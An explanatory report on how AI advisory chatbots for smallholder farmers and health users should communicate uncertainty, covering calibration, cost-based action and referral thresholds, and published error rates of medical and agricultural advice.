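# How AI advisers should communicate uncertainty when users act on advice at high personal cost

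## What are AI advisers for farmers and patients, and who pays for their mistakes?

An AI adviser is a chatbot that people consult about practical decisions, such as what to spray on a crop or whether to see a doctor, and whose advice they may follow. Nearly all current advisers run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Some are general products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people ask about their health among many other things. Charities and companies have built others for a single group of users, such as farmers.

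The farming services are meant for smallholders, who farm small plots, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the world's more than 570 million farms are smallholdings. Smallholders traditionally take their questions to extension officers, local advisers employed by a government, company or charity. There are too few officers to meet the recommended ratio of one for every 400 farmers. Kenya's government estimates that the country has about one for every 1,000, and *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) cites other estimates as low as one for every 4,000.

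### From a question to an action

Collis and colleagues describe an imagined call to a typical farming service. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, whose usual rains are late, asks in Swahili when she should plant. A speech recognition model transcribes her question, and a translation model translates it into English. The system classifies the question as being about beans and needing a weather forecast, which it requests from an outside provider. It then searches its documents for planting advice and calendars suited to beans in Kenya under that forecast. A language model uses this information to write an answer, and the system translates it into Swahili and converts it to speech. The farmer hears the reply five to eight seconds after asking, and can then plant her seed or keep it and wait.

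In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up documents before answering. This ties the reply to material that qualified staff have checked, mostly manuals and guidelines from research institutes and government agencies, and gives the operator some control over what the model works from. It does not guarantee a correct answer, because the search can return the wrong passage and the model can add things that no passage contains. Errors also occur before the language model receives the question. Collis and colleagues report that software handling Hindi mistook "mushroom" for a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, and that translation programs rendered some spellings of the word for paddy as "money". After such an error, the caller may hear a fluent answer to a different question from the one she asked.

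A health exchange usually has fewer parts. In an invented but ordinary case, a woman who began a new blood pressure tablet last week feels dizzy at nine in the evening, when her clinic has closed. (About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Healthcare Dive.) She types in her symptoms and asks whether to skip tonight's dose. The model answers from its training and what she has typed. If she lives in the United States and has connected her medical records, an option described in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it can also use her list of medicines and recent test results. The reply might explain that dizziness is common with a new tablet like hers, ask about other symptoms and suggest that she ring a pharmacist. She then decides whether to take the tablet.

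### The services and their users

The non-profit Digital Green launched Farmer.Chat in October 2022. A farmer chooses a crop and asks a question by voice, text or photograph. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a coffee grower asks about the benefits of the Ruiru variety and learns about its yield potential and disease resistance. The answer includes a voice note for those who cannot read. The service had about 15,000 farmers when Singh and colleagues described it in 2024. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports that by June 2026 it had reached more than 1.6 million farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Zimbabwe and had given over 8 million answers in 16 languages.

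Low cost makes this scale possible. Digital Green's product page, *FarmerChat*, puts the price of one answer at under four cents. The organisation's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) attributes part of the saving to small models such as GPT-4o mini, which Digital Green has trained further for farming. A smallholder and a paying ChatGPT subscriber may therefore be taking advice from models of very different strength.

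Farmer.Chat was also one of five services in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) initiative, a two-year programme in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation funded the programme with a $4 million grant, and the German development agency GIZ ran it. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes the five services. They share the general design of the Embu example but differ in how farmers reach them and what they cover.

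| Service | Main organisations | How farmers reach it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer.Chat | Digital Green, Karya, Gooey.ai | App, WhatsApp, Telegram | More than 40 crops |
| Mshauri | Opportunity International, DigiFarm, Gooey.ai | WhatsApp | Farmers' questions in Kenya; an earlier version served support agents in Malawi |
| Omnichannel Digital Assistant | Viamo, Producers Direct, HarvestPlus, Sahaj | Voice hotline, SMS, WhatsApp | Mainly nutrient-enriched crops, such as high-iron beans |
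| dynAg | International Rice Research Institute, CIMMYT and partners | App, voice hotline | Paddy, mushrooms, onions and kitchen gardens in Bihar |
| Tech4Her | DeHaat, Dalberg | WhatsApp, web app, call centre | Pests and diseases of more than 40 crops, for women farmers and extension officers |

In the first half of 2025, the research firm 60 Decibels telephoned 824 farmers drawn at random from the five services' contact lists. A third did not find the information easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling reported this more often. The share among smallholders is probably higher, since 30% of the sample had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification and 78% had a smartphone. Half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said this was because they could not get the inputs or could not afford to act. Satisfaction was still high, and farmers who would not recommend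 a service mainly cited incomplete or irrelevant information.

A second survey, 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, covered 450 Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat. Seven in ten had applied its advice in the previous 30 days, the same share that Digital Green reports for its active users overall. Nearly all (99%) called the recommendations trustworthy, although some found the replies too long or complex. For 83%, it was the first digital service of its type they had used. The farmers reported all this themselves, in a survey that 60 Decibels ran with the service's operator, so the findings are better evidence of trust than of good results. At the time of the AIEP survey, partners were still preparing trials of the effect on yields and incomes.

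Far more people ask about health. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. Its earlier report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), gave a daily figure of more than 40 million and put healthcare at over 5% of all messages. OpenAI is counting the use of its own product, and its figures include people preparing for an appointment as well as people deciding what to do about a symptom. Independent polls confirm that this use is common, at least in the United States. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or reaching care also played a part, particularly for younger adults. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots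 for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that users' reasons include making their own diagnoses, and that nearly all users find the information helpful.

### Who bears the loss

A programmer who gets faulty code from a chatbot can usually run it, see it fail and ask again within minutes. The bean farmer finds out weeks later, and she bears the loss. Collis and colleagues warn that wrong advice can do farmers substantial material harm, yet a bad answer costs the operator the same few cents as a good one. The operator may also lose some reputation or, in some places, face a legal claim. Checking the advice is left to the user. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, but not everyone has a provider. In the Kenyan survey, 87% of farmers knew of no good alternative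 to Farmer.Chat, and NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found trust in AI slightly higher among people without regular access to care. The people who rely most on AI advice may therefore be those least able to get a second opinion.

Many of these losses are also irreversible. Suppose, with invented figures, that seed for the plot costs $60 and the family has $40 in savings. The farmer plants after a false start to the rains and the seedlings die. She cannot afford to buy the seed again, and even with a loan she would have missed the right weeks for planting. A richer neighbour with the same loss has a poor season, while this farmer may have to sell an animal to eat. In medicine, a person who waits overnight with signs of a stroke may lose abilities that no later treatment restores. A farmer, who has one season at a time, cannot think in averages the way an operator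 that answers millions of questions can.

The loss is also hard to trace to the advice. 60 Decibels tried to match Kenyan farmers' actions to the advice they received, under favourable conditions, since it had Digital Green's records of each farmer's last three questions and the replies. Interviewers reminded farmers of their questions, but not the replies, and asked what they had done. Nearly all (96%) remembered at least one question, and 66% reported acting on a reply. Of those who reported acting, 80% described something that at least partly matched the recommendation. The other 20% credited Farmer.Chat with an action it had apparently not recommended. Tracing actions to advice was even harder in the AIEP survey, because many of the people telephoned did not recall the service by name or description.

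Even when a user clearly acted on the advice, it can be hard to tell whether the advice caused the outcome. Beans that die in a dry month might have died whatever the planting date, and an illness that gets worse after a delay might have got worse anyway. Operators therefore hear little about their advisers' worst answers. Farmer.Chat invites users to give a reply an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but nobody can know whether advice about planting was right until months later.

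### Three sources of uncertainty

An adviser can be unsure about the Embu farmer's planting date for quite different reasons, and what it should do depends on the reason.

The model may lack the knowledge to answer. Language models do not always recognise farmers' local words for crops, pests and diseases, and the document stores of the AIEP services sometimes lacked key crops or practical advice for a region. Patients with a rare disease, or on a newly approved drug, can face the same gap. Someone else often knows the answer, so the adviser can consult a better source or refer the case to a human expert.

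In other cases the user has left out a fact that would change the answer. The Embu farmer did not mention her soil, her bean variety or whether she can water the plot. Agronomists ran into this problem constantly when they assembled 114 test questions for the AIEP initiative. Collis and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the right answer depends so much on weather, soil and farm practice that it is hard to define a single correct one. The woman with the new tablet may not have mentioned that she fainted this morning. It helps if the adviser asks a clarifying question when the answer would change the recommendation. Connected medical records can fill some of the gaps, but they go out of date, and OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Changing "mushroom" to "mosquito" has much the same effect, except that the user did supply the fact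 and the software lost it.

Some uncertainty also comes from the unpredictability of the world. Even with perfect knowledge of agronomy and a full description of the field, nobody could tell the farmer exactly when the rain will start or what price beans will fetch at harvest. A doctor with every test result may still not know whether an infection will clear by itself. Better forecasts reduce this uncertainty, but asking the user more questions does little to reduce it, and the most an adviser can truthfully offer is the chances of each outcome.

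All three can affect the same reply. If the adviser then says only "I am not sure", the farmer cannot tell whether to call an extension officer, describe her soil, or plant half the plot now and half in two weeks.

### Confidence, calibration and reliance

Confidence is the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, that its answer is right. If an adviser recommends planting this week with 70% confidence, it is giving a 30% chance that the recommendation is wrong.

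Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An adviser that gives 200 answers at 70% confidence is well calibrated at that level if 140 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 100 are. An adviser can be well calibrated without being knowledgeable. For example, if it answered every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin and stated 50% confidence each time, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

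Appropriate reliance means that a user follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. A farmer who follows all of them relies appropriately 80 times and overrelies 20 times. A more selective farmer who follows 60 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones relies appropriately only 75 times (60 followed, 15 rejected). But if following a wrong recommendation costs $50 and rejecting a right one costs $10, the first farmer loses $1,000 and the selective farmer loses $450.

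To be selective in this way, a farmer needs some sign of which answers to doubt, such as calibrated confidence. The Kenyan survey cannot show whether farmers are being selective. 60 Decibels measured reliance by comparing what farmers did with what Farmer.Chat had recommended. Measuring appropriate reliance would also require comparing the recommendations with what was right for each field.

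## How sure must an adviser be before it recommends a costly step?

The confidence an adviser needs depends on how much the user gains if the advice is right and loses if it is wrong. Suppose a farmer photographs spotted leaves, and a chatbot names a fungal disease and a spray that controls it. If the diagnosis is right, spraying leaves her $100 better off than not spraying, after the cost of the spray. If it is wrong, the spray does nothing and she loses $60.

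### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right. Treating the crop then brings an average of 100p − 60(1 − p) dollars, and leaving it alone brings nothing. Treating is better when 100p is larger than 60(1 − p), which happens when p exceeds 60/160, or 37.5%. For any gain G and loss L, acting is better on average when

p > L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of being right above which acting on a recommendation is better than not acting. It can be well below one half. If 100 farmers each treat their crops based on a diagnosis that has a 40% chance of being right, about 40 will gain a total of $4,000 and about 60 will lose a total of $3,600, leaving the group about $400 ahead even though most of the diagnoses were wrong.

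How confident an adviser must be depends on what the user stands to lose if the advice is wrong and gain if it is right. Picking off the spotted leaves costs the farmer $2 in wasted labour if the diagnosis is wrong and gains $30 if it is right, so the threshold for recommending it is about 6%. Pulling up the whole crop loses $900 if the diagnosis is wrong and gains $100 if it is right, so the threshold is 90%.

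### Why a poorer farmer needs more certainty

The formula treats every dollar as equally valuable, but losing $60 hurts a farmer more if she has little else. Economists often describe this with logarithmic utility, under which halving a person's money hurts as much as doubling it helps. A farmer with w dollars should then treat the crop if

p ln(w + 100) + (1 − p) ln(w − 60) > ln w.

Solving for p gives a threshold of ln(w/(w − 60)) / ln((w + 100)/(w − 60)). For a farmer with $1,000, this is about 39%, close to the 37.5% threshold for someone indifferent to risk. For a farmer with $100, it is ln 2.5 / ln 5, or about 57%.

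Suppose the chatbot is 50% confident and recommends the spray to both farmers. The spray brings each farmer $20 on average. For the farmer with $1,000, taking the gamble is as good as gaining about $17 for certain. For the farmer with $100, who will end up with either $200 or $40, following the same advice is as bad as losing about $11 for certain.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, found a similar split in real chatbot advice. They put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate the safety of each reply on a seven-point scale. When this judge knew nothing about the user, it rated the replies at about 5, or "safe". When it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, its ratings of the same replies fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, the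 ratings stayed at 5 or 6. The researchers did not validate the judge against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### Safety first

Nobody has measured the farmer's utility, so the logarithmic curve is only a convenient assumption. In an older account from the 1970s, the political scientist James C. Scott argued that peasants living close to subsistence fear ruin, so they prefer the seeds and methods least likely to end in disaster, even if others bring more on average.

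Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, states this idea precisely. The farmer has a disaster level of income, below which the consequences are especially severe. For example, she might have to sell the buffalo that pulls her plough and then give up the land. She also sets a maximum risk of falling below that level, such as 5%. She rules out every method with a higher risk and picks the most profitable of the rest. If no method is safe enough, she picks the one with the lowest risk.

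Under this rule, three farmers who each have $100 can need very different levels of confidence. The first must keep $50 to feed her family. A wrong diagnosis would leave her with $40, so she should treat the crop only if the chatbot is at least 95% sure. The second can manage on $30, so neither outcome threatens her and she can use the ordinary threshold of 37.5%. The third owes $150 to a lender who will take her land if she defaults. She is certain to default if she leaves the crop alone, so the spray is worth trying at any confidence above zero.

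A study that followed 472 people for 12 months, described in Scimex's *Poor decisions*, linked poverty both to avoiding risks and to taking them. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, use "desperation threshold" for the point where a small further loss becomes a disaster. Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, found that most people just above this threshold put safety first. Risky behaviour was rare, and appeared in severe hardship when people had no outside support. An adviser that knows only that a user is poor should therefore expect caution, but it will sometimes be wrong.

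Samuel Popkin criticized Scott's safety-first account in *The Rational Peasant* (1979). In a passage that Cochrane quotes in *Thought Provokers*, Popkin objects to romantic portraits of village life, which he thinks lead to wrong diagnoses of peasants' present problems. This objection concerns the village as a community, and a family could still fear ruin in the harsher village he describes.

Roumasset's own evidence is a more direct challenge. In *The Microeconomics of Agricultural Development*, Roumasset (2024) tested many economists' belief that fear of loss kept poor farmers from using enough fertiliser. He studied Philippine rice growers of the early 1970s, comparing the amount each farmer used with the amount the safety-first rule implied and the amount that would bring the highest average profit. The profit rule, with an allowance for slow learning, fitted only slightly better, because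 the two rules gave nearly the same amount for most farmers. The result is good evidence that caution did not limit fertiliser use, but weaker evidence of what these farmers would have done if the profitable choice had also put the farm at risk.

Roumasset also rejects utility curves like the logarithm because, he argues, real farmers could not do the calculation. He quotes the economist Richard Day: "Rational men do not behave according to models that smart men can't solve." This is an objection to using the logarithm to describe how farmers think. An adviser can still use it to estimate how much a loss would hurt, as long as it does not treat the 57% as a measurement of any real person.

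### When to pay for an expert

Suppose the farmer can also ask an extension officer, who can diagnose the disease with certainty, at a cost of c dollars in fees, bus fares and lost work. She then sprays only if the officer confirms the disease, so referral brings her an average of 100p − c dollars. This is better than leaving the crop alone when p is above c/100, and better than spraying at once when p is below 1 − c/60. If c is $10, a farmer who is indifferent to risk should see the officer whenever the chatbot's confidence is between 10% and 83%. Below 10%, the disease is too unlikely to justify the cost, and above 83%, the officer would too rarely stop her from spraying.

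Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an item instead of classifying it. In the usual version, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers, which is to reject when the probability of either one lies between c and 1 − c. The farmer's range has the same form, except that her two mistakes have different costs, $100 for missing the disease and $60 for spraying unnecessarily.

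As the expert becomes more expensive, the range shrinks from both ends. It closes at the action threshold of 37.5% when c reaches $37.50, and above that price referral is never worthwhile. For other gains and losses, the limit is GL/(G + L). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives a looser general condition, that a rejection must cost less than an error. A $50 visit would meet that condition here but would not be worth the money, because it exceeds the $37.50 limit.

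The limits are different for the farmer with $100 and logarithmic utility.

| Cost of seeing the expert | Refer if indifferent to risk | Refer if she has $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% to 83% | 14% to 94% |
| $30 | 30% to 50% | 40% to 77% |
| $40 | Never | 52% to 65% |

The poorer farmer has more reason to see the officer, because he protects her from a loss she can hardly bear. Seeing him can be worth up to about $44 to her, nearly half of what she owns. Where officers are scarce, though, seeing one costs her more if the disease spreads while she waits.

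When the chatbot's probability is 50% and the extension officer is in the next village, both farmers should make the $10 trip to see him. If the trip costs $40, the farmer who is indifferent to risk should spray without seeing him, and the farmer with $100 should leave the crop alone. A chatbot that ends every uncertain answer with "consult your local extension officer" would then give both of them bad advice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, which a service needs if its users live at different distances from help.

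### When doing nothing is the costly mistake

The safe choice in the crop example is to do nothing, but in medicine it is often to act. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a man's arm suddenly goes numb one evening. The chatbot estimates a 2% chance of a stroke and a far higher chance of a trapped nerve. Going to hospital costs him $50. If it is a stroke, going at once prevents harm that he would pay $5,000 to avoid. Going is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a stroke is above 50/5,000, or 1%, so the chatbot should tell him to go. Saying "This is probably a trapped nerve" would be true and well calibrated, but it could persuade him to stay at home.

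Dislike of risk now lowers the threshold, because the hospital visit works like insurance. If the man has $10,000 and the harm is as bad for him as losing half of it, the threshold under logarithmic utility is about 0.7%. So a cautious adviser should need more confidence to recommend the spray and less to recommend the hospital. This changes if he needed the $50 for food, because going to the hospital then carries a serious risk of its own.

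Doctors use the same formula to set what they call the treatment threshold, where G is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and L is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a test. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above a higher one, and otherwise tests and acts on the result. The range between the two thresholds corresponds to the farmer's referral range, with a test in place of the officer.

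Real tests, unlike the imaginary officer, make mistakes. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* therefore recommends testing a patient who is below the treatment threshold only if a positive result would raise the probability of disease above it. The man with the numb arm is already above his 1% threshold, so another question from the chatbot would help him only if the answer could bring the chance of a stroke below 1%.

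### Do models apply the threshold themselves?

A language model that knows the stakes could do this arithmetic before it answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when it is 100. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering almost every question. Telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made almost no difference.

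The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's scaled score from −0.54 to −0.09. That is a large improvement, but abstaining on every question would have scored zero. The models were so overconfident on this exam that many wrong answers still passed the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

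Older models also had trouble combining the steps. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Wu, Tam and colleagues gave six of them multiple-choice questions for which a wrong answer lost a point and a right one earned nothing. The best policy was to refuse every question, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of them. When the researchers removed the questions and left a plain gamble with the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. With other payoffs, the models refused some questions even though a random guess would have gained points on average.

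Wu and colleagues got better results by asking for an answer, a confidence and a decision in separate requests. On medical licensing questions with a penalty of eight points, the average score rose from −0.57 to −0.16. With low penalties, it fell slightly. Unless training with threshold-based rewards changes this behaviour, operators would do better to put the rule in their own software than to rely on the model's judgement. The software must also assign a realistic value to not answering. Both experiments scored abstention at zero, but the man with the numb arm may come to serious harm if the chatbot declines to answer.

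Errors in stated confidence do the most harm when they change the user's decision. Suppose the crop chatbot reports 60% confidence but is right only 40% of the time. The farmer with $1,000 sprays and still comes out very slightly ahead on average, because 40% is just above her threshold of 39%. The farmer with $100 also sprays, because 60% is above her threshold of 57%, but at the true 40%, spraying is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $24.

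### One verdict or a probability for each user to judge

An operator would need to know each user's savings, debts and distance from help to apply the right threshold. It could instead give the probability and let users decide. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue for this with a mathematical framework in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They used the framework to design forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent to 38 million farmers. In their model, the forecaster knows more about the weather, and each farmer knows more about her own land, money and alternatives. The forecaster can send probabilities but cannot give individual advice.

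Their first proposition is that calibrated probabilities leave every farmer at least as well off, on average, as a yes-or-no forecast made from them. A farmer who hears the probability can work out the yes-or-no forecast and follow it, or do something else if that suits her better. In the crop example, no single cut-off serves both farmers. A chatbot that says "treat" whenever it is at least 50% sure harms the farmer with $100 at the lower end of that range. If it waits until it is 57% sure, the farmer with $1,000 misses treatments that were worth about $17 to her.

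Forecasting is harder when there are many users whose thresholds are unknown, because the probabilities have to be accurate along the whole scale. A user with a known threshold needs to learn only which side of it the probability is on. If her threshold is 80%, it makes no difference to her whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *U-Calibration* (2023) studies the problem of unknown thresholds and describes a forecasting method that limits the regret of every user who acts on the forecasts, whatever her payoffs.

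Calibration alone does not make a forecast worth having. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), people who act on calibrated forecasts do no worse than if they had known only how often the event happens overall. Farmers usually know more than that. If 30% of spotted leaves in a district have the fungus, a chatbot could answer "30%" every time and still be calibrated. A farmer who has just seen the disease in her neighbour's field already has a better estimate, and she will be worse off if she replaces it with the chatbot's.

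Aitken and colleagues assume in their second proposition that some farmers take a forecast at face value and drop their own beliefs. Such farmers are sure to be no worse off on average only if the forecast is calibrated and already accounts for the facts they assume the forecaster also knows. For the monsoon, the most important of these facts is whether the rains have begun. In one region of India, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. Given that they have not started by then, which any farmer there can see, the chance is 42%. The AI weather models did not reliably beat this simple updating more than about a week ahead, so the team combined the two.

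Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that a skilful forecast doesn't prove that the farming advice based on it is good. They want evidence that the advice is better than what farmers, who know their own land, would do with the same weather information. A chatbot that recommends a planting date should have to meet the same standard.

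### Better off with a lower average income

Good advice can also lower average income. Aitken and colleagues prove this with an example about drought insurance, in which the farmer's utility is the square root of her income. Without insurance, she earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, she earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Droughts come one year in ten, so she does best without insurance, with an average income of 90 and an average utility of 9.

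Now she receives an accurate forecast. In eight years out of ten it rules out a drought, and in the other two it gives a 50% chance of one. She buys insurance only in those two years. Because the insurance costs slightly more than it pays out on average, her average income falls to 89.7, but her utility rises to 9.3. In a trial that compared only incomes, the forecast would appear to have harmed her.

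A trial in a single season can also miss the benefit of acting on a forecast. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and no flood comes, the trial measures what the precautions cost but not what they would have saved in a flood. Aitken and colleagues propose counting the farmers who change a decision after a forecast. Under their assumptions, this number is, on average, no higher than the number who benefit from receiving forecasts, and it is easier to measure than income.

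### If users misread the probabilities

All of these results assume that users understand the forecast. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues describe an agency that announces a 90% chance of rain in the coming week. Farmers take this to mean that a lot of rain is coming and spend money protecting their fields from a flood that the agency did not predict. Because they changed their decisions, the proposed count would include them among the people the forecast helped.

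The argument against verdicts can also fail when people misread probabilities. If the farmer with $100 hears "50%" as a recommendation and sprays, she takes a gamble as bad for her as losing $11. A plain "do not treat" would have prevented that, but it would also have made the farmer with $1,000 miss a gamble worth $17. Which message does less harm depends on how many people misread the number and how poor they are. Aitken and colleagues accept that understanding varies with wording and context, and they used focus groups with farmers to help design their messages.

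A chatbot can also ask about a user's circumstances, an option that their framework leaves out. It could tell the farmer that the diagnosis is as likely to be wrong as right, ask whether she could manage if she lost $60, and advise her accordingly. That may not be enough. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to users' questions, choosing either those people said they would mention or those professionals thought most relevant to safety. Even then, the chatbots' replies to highly vulnerable users remained less safe than they looked to a judge who knew nothing about the user.

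## How often are the advisers wrong, and can they tell?

An action threshold helps only if the adviser's confidence is close to its real chance of being right. That chance is now high on exams. Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, which summarises a study in *Nature Medicine*. But exam questions supply the necessary facts and a few possible answers, one of which is right. Advice about a sick person or a failing crop usually has several parts, and it can do harm if one is false or missing.

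### Errors in medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error. They selected 100 cases across ten specialties from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists, and altered details to protect the patients. For each case, they listed the steps a doctor might plausibly take next, such as ordering a urine test or starting a drug, which gave 4,249 steps in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every step from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

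An adviser should recommend steps rated 7 to 9, so leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending a step rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission. Steps rated 4 to 6 are debatable, and neither including nor omitting them counts as an error. The potential harm from an error increases as the rating gets further from 5, from mild at 3 or 7 to severe at 1 or 9. The team counted an error as severe only if all three raters did. For a simple urinary infection, the right steps include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids or sending the patient to the emergency room would be an error.

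In the 2026 version, the team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. A doctor who followed the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so dangerous advice was usually reasonable except that it left out something important.

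Some answers were dangerous because of what they recommended. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to her immunotherapy and wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose with preventive drugs and a slower infusion.

No patient received the advice, so these percentages describe hypothetical risks. A language model graded the replies strictly, often counting a step as missing if the reply implied it without stating it. But its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another. Patients who ask a chatbot themselves may fare better or worse than these figures suggest, because their questions are often simpler than those a doctor sends to a specialist, but they know less about which details to mention.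 All the systems did worse when the researchers added or changed details that the specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice.

The team also ran a randomised trial to measure how much a chatbot helps doctors. Each of 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The plans scored higher when physicians had access to AI, but still lower than those of the leading models working alone. Physicians who used the chatbot sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if physicians had included everything the chatbot suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own and the chatbot's, because the two tended to miss different things. A patient has no medical plan of her own to combine with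 the chatbot's, so she is unlikely to add what it leaves out.

### How newer models score

Companies have since published results for newer systems. Doximity's chief medical officer, Phull (2026), reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's clinical tool did better on NOHARM than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A November 2026 press release, PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, reports scores of 88.6% for Medscape's own model and 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0% for its three best competitors.

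NOHARM's main score combines how many of the right steps a reply includes with how many of its steps are right, and it gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. An 88.6% score therefore does not mean that 11.4% of the cases were dangerous. The scores show that the best systems are improving on this test, but vendors chose which results to advertise.

It is also unclear whether patients and doctors should prefer specialised tools. In NOHARM the clinical tools beat the general models, whereas the *Nature Medicine* study found the opposite. According to EMARKETER, GPT scored 88.0% on open-ended health conversations in that study, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate, which are both clinical tools. Unlike the conversation test, NOHARM gives most weight to completeness on specialist cases, and a tool designed for doctors may do well on those but badly in a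 conversation with a worried patient.

### Errors in farming advice

Nobody has published an equivalent of NOHARM for farming, but Digital Green has done something similar for Bihar. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how four agricultural experts corrected answers to 11,966 farmers' questions. Software then split each corrected answer into "Golden Facts", which a farmer can act on and an expert can check. For example, rice needs its first 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting. The average answer contained about nine of these facts.

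To grade a model, the researchers split its reply in the same way and compared the two lists. Recall is the share of the Golden Facts that appear in the reply. Precision is the share of the reply's facts that appear among the Golden Facts. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, had a recall of 26.2%, so it gave the farmer between two and three of the nine facts an expert would have told her. Digital Green then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on questions paired with the experts' facts. Recall rose to 50.3%, or between four and five facts out of nine.

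After fine-tuning, precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3% because the model said more, and some of what it added was not on the experts' list. True statements that the experts left out also lower precision, so this does not mean that nearly half of the advice was false. Direct contradictions of the experts were much rarer. On 200 pesticide questions, they fell from 3.2% to 1.4% (from about six to about three) after fine-tuning and a further step in which a second model turned the facts into a friendly reply. That difference could be due to chance. Each version gave doses of more than double the recommended amount at most twice.

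More training data did not always help. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 62,000 examples that mixed experts' work with machine-written answers, its recall was 23.6%, lower than without fine-tuning.

The study is weak evidence of how often the live Farmer.Chat service is wrong, because the service searches documents before it answers, while the tested models had to rely on their training. The best model without fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a recall of 42.1%. The tested models were also older, and current ones would probably do better. Larger models did not always have higher recall, though. The very large Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2 scored below GPT-4o mini, perhaps because the prompt did not suit them.

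A stronger model may still give advice that suits a different place. Rice pest advice that is right in Bihar can be wrong in western Kenya, because the pests differ and the two governments approve different pesticides. Singh and colleagues found that basic principles, such as the ratios of nutrients a crop needs, carry over between countries, but that planting calendars and pesticide products need local experts.

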